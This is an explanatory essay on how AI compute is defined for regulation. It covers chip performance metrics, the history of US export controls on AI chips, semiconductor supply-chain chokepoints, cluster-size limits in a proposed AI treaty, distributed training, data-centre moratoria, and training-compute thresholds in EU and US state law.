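TPP is a theoretical peak, and real programs fall well short of it. When Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training runs, they assume that the chips achieve half their peak speed. Programs fall short because parts of the chip spend time waiting for data. How long they wait depends largely on the chip's memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Memory has a capacity, which is how much data it holds, and a bandwidth, which is how fast data moves between it and the processor.

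Memory matters most when somebody runs a model. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the weights again for each token. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. The H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, while the multiplication takes less than one. For a single user, a chip with twice the TPP and the same memory would generate text no faster.

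NVIDIA's H20, made for the Chinese market, has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory moves 4 terabytes a second. Judged by memory speed alone, it would generate text about a fifth faster than the H100. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them, and processing speed then matters more. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at training.

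Memory capacity matters more the longer a model works, because the chip keeps a running record of everything the model has read and written. The bank's agent might spend all night on one fault and build up a long record. With the 70-gigabyte model loaded, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for that record and an H200 has 71. The two chips have almost the same TPP, so a rule that used TPP alone would treat them as identical.

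When the American rules began in 2022, the main worry was training, so it was reasonable to measure chips by raw processing power. That measure has become less suitable as developers get more of their results from models that work for hours and from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write out enormous numbers of attempts. Drafters could add limits on memory bandwidth and capacity, but each would give chip designers another limit to design around.

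### How American officials kept rewriting the definition

The US export-control threshold for supercomputers rose from 195 million theoretical operations a second to 1,500 million in 1994. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into tiers and set a licensing threshold of 7,000 million for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. That threshold rose to 12,300 million in 1999, 85,000 million in 2001 and 190,000 million in 2002. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer with pictures of tanks, because the export rules treated it as a supercomputer.

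In 2006 the Commerce Department also stopped using theoretical operations as its unit. They had suited a single large machine, but by then most supercomputers were thousands of ordinary processors wired together. The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counted only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits and gave some types of processor more weight than others. The new threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires 64-bit precision, but neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer, so this measure was of little use for AI chips.

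The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security therefore set a new test in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computation that Chinese companies could get for frontier AI, military or civilian. A chip met the test if it had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a figure that ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) also gives. Measuring the speed between chips made sense because a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly share results.

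The export rule covered only chips that met both its thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of connections to other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both, so the company made the A800, with the same processor and slower connections. It later modified the H100 in the same way.

| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Connection to other chips (gigabytes a second) |
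|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800, for China | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two rules, one on chips and one on the machines that make them, which it said were meant to reinforce those of 2022. The chip rule dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule, and the A800 and H800 were now covered. The Bureau also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have assembled the same power from a larger number of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 came under the rule at a density of 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under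 it at a density of 3.2.

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls below both thresholds. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) confirms that NVIDIA designed it to comply, and notes that its strength in inference still made it extremely valuable. It's hard to blame NVIDIA for designing a chip to meet limits the government had published.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. The rule covered memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* interprets the change as an attempt to prevent loopholes.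 The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it applied only to memory sold separately, so NVIDIA could still ship H20s with the memory already attached.

The government closed that gap in April 2025 without publishing a new threshold. It told NVIDIA directly that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed, now needed a licence. By the summer it had relented. Phenomenal World credits personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, who argued that America gains if China depends on American chips. Security experts and former officials called the reversal a strategic misstep. Then the US Commerce Secretary said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and angry Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip.

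President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Under the resulting rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials consider an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They presume denial for chips above either limit. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

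Technology doesn't fully explain these numbers. The H200 has more than three times the TPP limit that the 2023 rule set for China, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,800, about 1% below the new limit. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* concludes that officials designed the rule to let specific products through, which would make the threshold effectively a list of approved chips.

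The January rule is the most carefully drafted of the series, though. Its definition of memory bandwidth covers every connection between the processor and its memory, wherever the memory sits, unless the exporter has already counted that connection as a link to other chips. A designer therefore can't hide bandwidth by moving memory elsewhere in the machine. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

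The rule also makes it difficult to export another chip designed for China, as the H20 was. The total processing performance of a chip's exports to China may not exceed half that of the same chip's sales to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have an export limit of zero. The rule's summary goes further and limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, but the operative clauses don't repeat this condition, so an exporter could dispute it.

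The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries without importing chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies from China and other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

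The new limit uses TPP alone, so a data centre full of H200s counts the same as one full of H100s, even though the H200s could run larger models for longer. Morrison Foerster note that this control does not cover memory sold separately. The Bureau exempted computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so the same chip can now fall inside or outside the rule depending on how it is used.

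Critics regard the whole record as a failure. Phenomenal World cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as proof, arguing that its developer either managed without restricted chips, which would make the controls irrelevant, or obtained them, which would mean the controls leaked. But a control can slow a project and make it more expensive without stopping it, and one good model can't show how many others China would have built with free access. Morrison Foerster's description of controls expanding "in fits and starts" seems fair. Dealing with the A800 took a year and dealing with the H20 took about eighteen months, and the H20 policy then lasted only about three months.

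### The stages behind the chip

A government that finds chips hard to define can move upstream, to the companies that make chips possible. Each stage has few suppliers.

| Stage | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Engineers lay out billions of transistors and check the design | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) |
| Lithography | Machines print the circuit pattern on silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands) for the most advanced machines; Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types |
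| Fabrication | A factory turns silicon wafers into processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) behind |
| Memory | Factories make and stack the memory chips for HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | A plant joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC, with a few competitors |

This concentration is the main reason Scher and colleagues believe an international body could track new AI chips. A regulator would have to deal with thousands of companies to watch every chip buyer, but only one to watch the most advanced lithography machines. These machines are also enormous and need constant maintenance from the manufacturer, so a buyer can't easily hide one or keep it running alone.

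If Anyone Builds It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as whatever people use "to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", with lithography and several other kinds of machine as examples. Any uncertainty about what counts as an AI chip therefore extends to the equipment. The definition also depends on how a machine is used, so a lithography machine counts while it prints AI chips but arguably not after the factory switches to phone chips.

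Export officials prefer to define chipmaking machines by what they can do. Only ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, so the wavelength is enough to define them. Older deep-ultraviolet machines are harder to define because factories use them for many kinds of chips, so officials use overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one layer of the pattern on top of the last. In 2023 the Dutch government required licences for machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. That October, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) set the limit at 2.4 nanometres for factories making advanced chips in China. The Americans therefore wanted to block some machines that the Dutch were still willing to sell.

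Such disagreements arise because the supply chain crosses so many borders, and controls in an ally's territory work only as far as the ally is willing to lose sales. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Japan and the Netherlands joined the American restrictions in 2023 through separate national decisions rather than a treaty. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that some US senators want to compel both countries to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

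For fabrication and packaging, officials can instead put the burden of proof on companies. A factory that receives a design from a customer may not know what the finished chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) requires factories and packaging plants in this position to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips, unless they can show otherwise or the US government trusts the designer. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer is based.

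This is far easier for an inspector than deciding what a chip was "primarily" designed for. But it burdens some honest companies because of where they are headquartered. Israel isn't among the countries whose designers can qualify as "authorized", so Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) expects immediate disruption for advanced chip designers based there unless they already have a separate approval.

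Design software is the weakest of these control points because it is a file, and a customer who already has a working copy may be able to keep using it. In May 2025 the United States told the main suppliers to stop selling it to China without a licence, then withdrew the order in July as part of a trade truce.

Any of these bottlenecks could ease. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre processors by 2023 without extreme ultraviolet machines. It used older machines to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and wastes more chips, but a government that cares more about supply than profit can accept that. Chinese companies are also working on their own HBM. A design that needed less HBM, or an optical processor that older factories could make, would weaken the controls even if nobody copied ASML's machines.

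Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical, but that the window for using them is already narrowing. Some proposals depend heavily on this window, such as building meters into chips to count their calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop such features, and four more years to get them into enough of the world's chips. A treaty that relied on them would need chip manufacturing to stay concentrated for most of a decade.

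In the meantime, China has bottlenecks of its own to use. It dominates the supply of several rare earths and other minerals that the technology industry needs, and in October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them. An American negotiator who threatens to cut off China's access to lithography machines now has to consider how factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands would manage without Chinese materials.

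## Deciding how many chips in one place count

An H100 is an AI chip under almost any definition, but nobody could build a frontier model with only one. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a realistic rate for training, would take about 240 years to do that. Ten thousand of them could do it in nine days. A rule covering every chip would burden many harmless owners, so drafters usually write rules for clusters instead, and have to decide how many chips make a cluster.

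At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (16 × 989 trillion × 0.4). Dividing the number of operations in a training run by that speed gives the time it takes. The table shows the same calculation for one chip and for 100,000.

| Size of training run | 1 H100 | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 10 months | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 8 years | 6 months | 42 minutes |
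| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 years | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 years | 500 years | 29 days |

A cluster also adds memory. During training, chips must store each weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. This usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, so an H100's 80 gigabytes are enough to train a model of about 5 billion weights. Developers split bigger models between chips, which must then exchange results constantly. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of corrections at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100's built-in links could send that to a neighbouring chip in under half a second, while a home broadband line of one gigabit a second would take about 19 minutes. A training run may need tens of thousands of such exchanges.

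A drafter therefore has to choose a total speed, an amount of memory, and a link speed above which separate machines count as one. The drafter should also define "one place" and specify whether it matters who owns the chips.

### The covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues would require member states to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that they have declared to inspectors. A set of chips is covered if its total speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or its total memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, which is the memory of 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same task.

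The speed limit applies to the sum of the chips' TPP and comes to 253,184. Two standard servers with eight H100s each reach it exactly and stay outside the rule, but adding a third server in the same building means the rule covers all 24 chips. The draft's other examples are NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. By the manufacturers' specifications, the first three come to roughly 180, 300 and 30 H100-equivalents. NVIDIA sells the NVL72 as a single machine, so a rule that counted machines would have missed it.

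The memory limit was added later. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website limits only speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that somebody could get around this by holding many small sets of chips, each below the limit, and using them together over the internet. MIRI simulated this kind of training by extrapolating from published experiments. It estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and makes the organiser use five times as many sets. Nobody has tried this kind of training at that scale, so the exact multiples should be treated with some caution.

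The effect on particular chips is easier to check.

| NVIDIA chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Most chips within the speed limit | Most chips within the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 | 15 | 9 |
| H20 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 | 47 | 53 |

The H200's TPP is 8 points above the H100's, just enough to exclude a sixteenth chip. The new limit matters most for the H20, since the old wording would have let an owner keep 106 of them unmonitored, with about eight times the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI describes the new limit as one on high-bandwidth memory, but the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which also covers the cheaper kind in gaming cards. The definition's wording is safer, because a manufacturer could avoid a limit on high-bandwidth memory by using another type.

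MIRI chose 25 gigabits a second because links inside AI clusters are faster than that, and almost all internet connections outside data centres are slower. The clause about working on the same task covers chips joined by slower links, so distributed training was already illegal under the old wording. But applying that clause requires evidence of what the chips were doing, and an owner whose small set was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

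The clause about location has the opposite problem. It covers unrelated chips, because it doesn't require any link between them or mention who owns them. Read literally, it would cover a block of flats in which 48 residents each own an RTX 4090, if gaming cards count as AI chips. Inspectors would presumably leave the residents alone, but the clause could more realistically affect a university whose departments each bought a server. A drafter could require the chips to have a common owner, but a company could then avoid the rule by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. The American rule on remote access counts chips by who can use them, which deals with subsidiaries better but requires good customer records.

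### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues chose the number partly to support their limits on training, which require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Their estimates of training time are shorter than those in the table above because they assume 8-bit calculations at half the peak speed. On those assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, which they call "somewhat impractical".

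The margin is much smaller for post-training. The draft bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and on the same assumptions 16 H100s would reach that in about ten weeks. Someone could therefore break the rule using unmonitored chips.

Cost was another reason for the limit of 16 chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. The last consideration was which sites inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The limit of 16 is therefore already lower than inspectors could enforce with confidence, yet the draft accepts that it might have to fall to 8, the number that Yudkowsky and Soares's book If Anyone Builds It called clearly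 safe.

The limit is arguably too strict. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 2,500 years at 40% of their peak. Even four times as many chips would need more than 600 years. But the size of cluster that matters shrinks every year as algorithms improve, so a limit that looks far too low at first may look reasonable later. That is a good reason to start low, though it would burden the owners of small clusters from the beginning.

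Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors present. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. It might be a greater burden for a hospital that bought its own chips to keep patient records on site.

Each state would have 120 days to move its clusters and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues also consider staged deadlines, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty. Inspectors could then start with the sites that are easiest to find, but a dishonest government would have longer to hide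 the rest.

### What a permitted cluster can run

Running a model takes far less memory than training it. At 8 bits per weight, a model with one trillion weights fills about 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits on 16 H100s with 280 gigabytes to spare. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, is about that size. The same chips could train a model of only about 80 billion weights with the usual methods.

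They could also run the big model at a useful speed. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, so even if it used all trillion weights, the cluster could in principle generate about 3,000 tokens a second. In practice, the spare memory would limit how many requests the cluster could handle at once, but many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them faster. Our bank could run several copies of its repair agent without being inspected.

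A limit set for training therefore does not restrict the use of trained models, and lowering it would not help much. A capable model with 70 billion weights fits on a single H100, so a cluster rule strict enough to stop people from running it would have to cover individual chips.

### The American threshold of 2023

The US executive order of October 2023 set a far higher threshold. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department was to define such clusters and update the definition regularly. Until it issued a definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected at over 100 gigabits a second, and could together theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. The connections could be indirect, so if one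 machine was linked to a second and the second to a third, all three counted.

That speed equals about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The order didn't specify a precision, though, and an H100 does twice as many operations at 8 bits, so a lawyer could have argued that 50,000 were enough to reach the threshold. The threshold was consistent with the order's reporting threshold for training runs, 10²⁶ FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform.

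All three conditions had to hold under the order, whereas any one connection is enough in Scher and colleagues' draft. The order could be narrow because it only required reports on very large projects. Ansari thinks it showed that the government can run such a system, but adds that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to mislead. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

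Probably no site met the threshold when President Biden signed the order. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the largest site in August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's AI company, reached 100,000 a month later and 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. If that pace has continued, the largest site in November 2026 has about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, thirteen times the order's threshold.

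Estimates of electric power also show how big these sites are. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts available for computing, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

The largest data centres hold only a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. A threshold that covers only the largest sites can be cheap to administer but still leave most of the computing power unreported.

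### Training across several sites

The 2023 order counted the chips in each data centre separately, on the assumption that a big training run happens in one place. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have been exempt, even if a fast cable joined them and they were used to train a single model.

In one common method, each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The sites then combine what their copies have learned and continue from the result. Combining less often allows a slower connection between sites, but the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

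Large companies already train across sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in more than one data centre, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was linking its new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin to work as one. Both companies have private fibre networks. Published training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. By the usual estimate, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

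It is uncertain how much further the internet method could go. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) takes seriously the possibility that recent algorithms would let developers train at frontier scale without a large data centre. MIRI's simulation also suggests that this may be possible, but that a secret run would need tens of thousands of small sets of chips. Any of the technicians needed to install and maintain them could report the project. Hiding such an operation seems harder to me than training the model, although a government could keep its technicians quiet more easily than a company could.

 

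Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips, because many data centres may come to work together and a secret building can be hard to find. They worried that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. One of their remedies is to limit the connection between a group of chips and the outside world. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links and an outside connection fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the corrections that training requires. A small site could then keep serving customers, but inspectors would need physical access to it.

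### Halting construction

Some campaigners want to stop companies from building new data centres, which would also restrict a precursor but wouldn't require counting chips. In December 2025, Sanders argued that a halt would give democracy a chance to catch up with the industry, and more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for one, mainly because of electricity prices, water use and emissions. Sanders introduced a moratorium bill in March 2026.

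For people worried about ASI, the best argument for a halt is that construction is slow and visible, and chips are useless without a building that can power and cool them. If the largest site doubles in size every seven months, even a two-year halt could prevent more than three doublings. A halt also wouldn't require agreement on how much computation is dangerous.

A halt would still need to define which data centres it covers, since many only store email and run websites. The Trump administration has written a definition in order to speed up construction. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. A hundred megawatts would power about 80,000 chips if each used as much electricity as an average American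 home. Projects of this size can qualify for loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

Power use is easy to measure from outside, but it is a rough guide to computation. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a site's owner could gain computing power by replacing its chips, without any construction. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

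Leahy and Alfour object that a halt would not stop ASI even if everybody obeyed it. Companies would put the money and talent into better algorithms, and their existing data centres could then run more powerful models. As evidence, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 now costs about $73, compared with perhaps $43,000 originally. The comparison is a little misleading, because the fall in cost reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms. The general point is still sound, and it applies to every limit on hardware, including the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

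They also expect companies to build elsewhere, such as in the United Arab Emirates or China. They cite a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once suggested starting a bidding war for the company among world powers. An old remark by one executive is weak evidence of what the industry would do now. The United States could also refuse to license chip exports to those sites, so moving abroad would be easy only if Washington halted construction without restricting chip exports. But export controls would not prevent China from building data centres with its own chips.

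These objections are strong against the claim that a halt would prevent ASI, but weaker against the claim that it would delay ASI. Companies are presumably spending so much on new sites because better algorithms alone would not get them as far. Someone who wants time to negotiate a treaty could therefore accept most of what Leahy and Alfour say and still support the halt.

Leahy and Alfour are open to some limits on data centres. Under the international agreement they prefer, countries that built data centres "above a certain level" might face export controls. They do not specify the level.

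## Deciding which trained models count

Limits on chips and data centres don't cover the models that developers have already trained. A trained model can help somebody build a more dangerous one in several ways. A developer can train it further, as the bank's developer does to turn a general model into a repair agent. Another company can train a smaller model on the original model's answers (distillation). The original model can also write practice problems with solutions for training a later model, and a laboratory can use it for the code and experiments that lead to its successor.

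Even a weak model can do a little of this, so a drafter needs a way to distinguish the models that matter from those that don't, such as spam filters. Nearly every draft uses training compute, the number of operations it took to train the model.

### Estimating training compute

For each token of training text, the model multiplies and adds once for every weight, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. So a rough estimate is:

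training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept 6 × weights × training tokens as an estimate of training compute for some large language models. One of their examples is a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

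DeepSeek-V3 needs more care, because it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the main European threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The lower figure is right, because the chips do no computation for weights that a token doesn't use. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token.

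A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about a fifth, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%.

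A compute threshold also needs a rule for counting operations at different precisions. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a 32-bit operation counts as two and an 8-bit operation still counts as one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, it would count a training run done entirely in 16-bit numbers as zero FLOP.

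All these figures come from the developers. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### The thresholds side by side

The EU AI Act sets one training-compute threshold, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines add a lower one. The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10²² but raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models it was based on were research projects of no commercial importance. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk".

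California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model that meets its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Smaller developers must still publish a report on each model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

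New York's RAISE Act originally used different tests from California's law, but later adopted California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so the cost test would have excluded hardly any developers who met the compute test until computing became cheaper. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million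 to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Treaty drafters generally set lower compute thresholds than legislatures do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What applies above it |
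|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, with more for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Miotti's treaty | 10²¹ | Compulsory safeguards |
| Miotti's treaty | 10²⁴ | A ban on building, possessing or using the model |
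| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Advance approval, using only techniques on an approved list |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10²³ | A ban on the training run |
| Scher and colleagues, any training | 10²⁴ | A ban on the training run |

So MIRI's draft would ban a training run a hundred times smaller than the smallest one California's law covers. The state laws are meant to identify a few leading companies. Scher and colleagues want to keep training below the level where it becomes dangerous. Nobody knows where that level is, so they leave a wide margin, partly to allow for better algorithms. The next table shows where some known models fall.

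| Model | Estimated FLOP | Over 10²⁴ | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's 10-billion-weight model | 6 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| The largest training runs of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

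The three models in the middle were close to the state of the art when they came out, and anyone can download their weights. Yet European law doesn't presume that any of them poses a systemic risk.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. Their own draft does not require existing models to be destroyed, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. Miotti's earlier treaty is closer to the naval one because it bans possession as well as development, so anyone who had kept a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would violate it.

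### What goes into the count

The formula covers training a model on a body of text, but developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways. Suppose the bank's developer has a model with 70 billion weights attempt a repair 100 times, then trains it on the best ten attempts. Generating all 100 attempts, at 10,000 tokens each and two operations per weight per token, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training on the best ten, at six operations per weight per token, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁶. A rule that counted only the training would miss about three quarters of the computation.

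The European Commission counts all 100 attempts towards the 10²⁵ threshold, because the developer needed the rejected ones to find the best. For the 10²³ threshold, it counts only computation that directly updates the weights, so the same training run can have two different official compute totals.

| Counts towards 10²⁵ | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All training that updates the weights, early or late | Safety tests and other evaluations |
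| Writing private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Writing synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training any older weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| | Training a separate model that scores attempts |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

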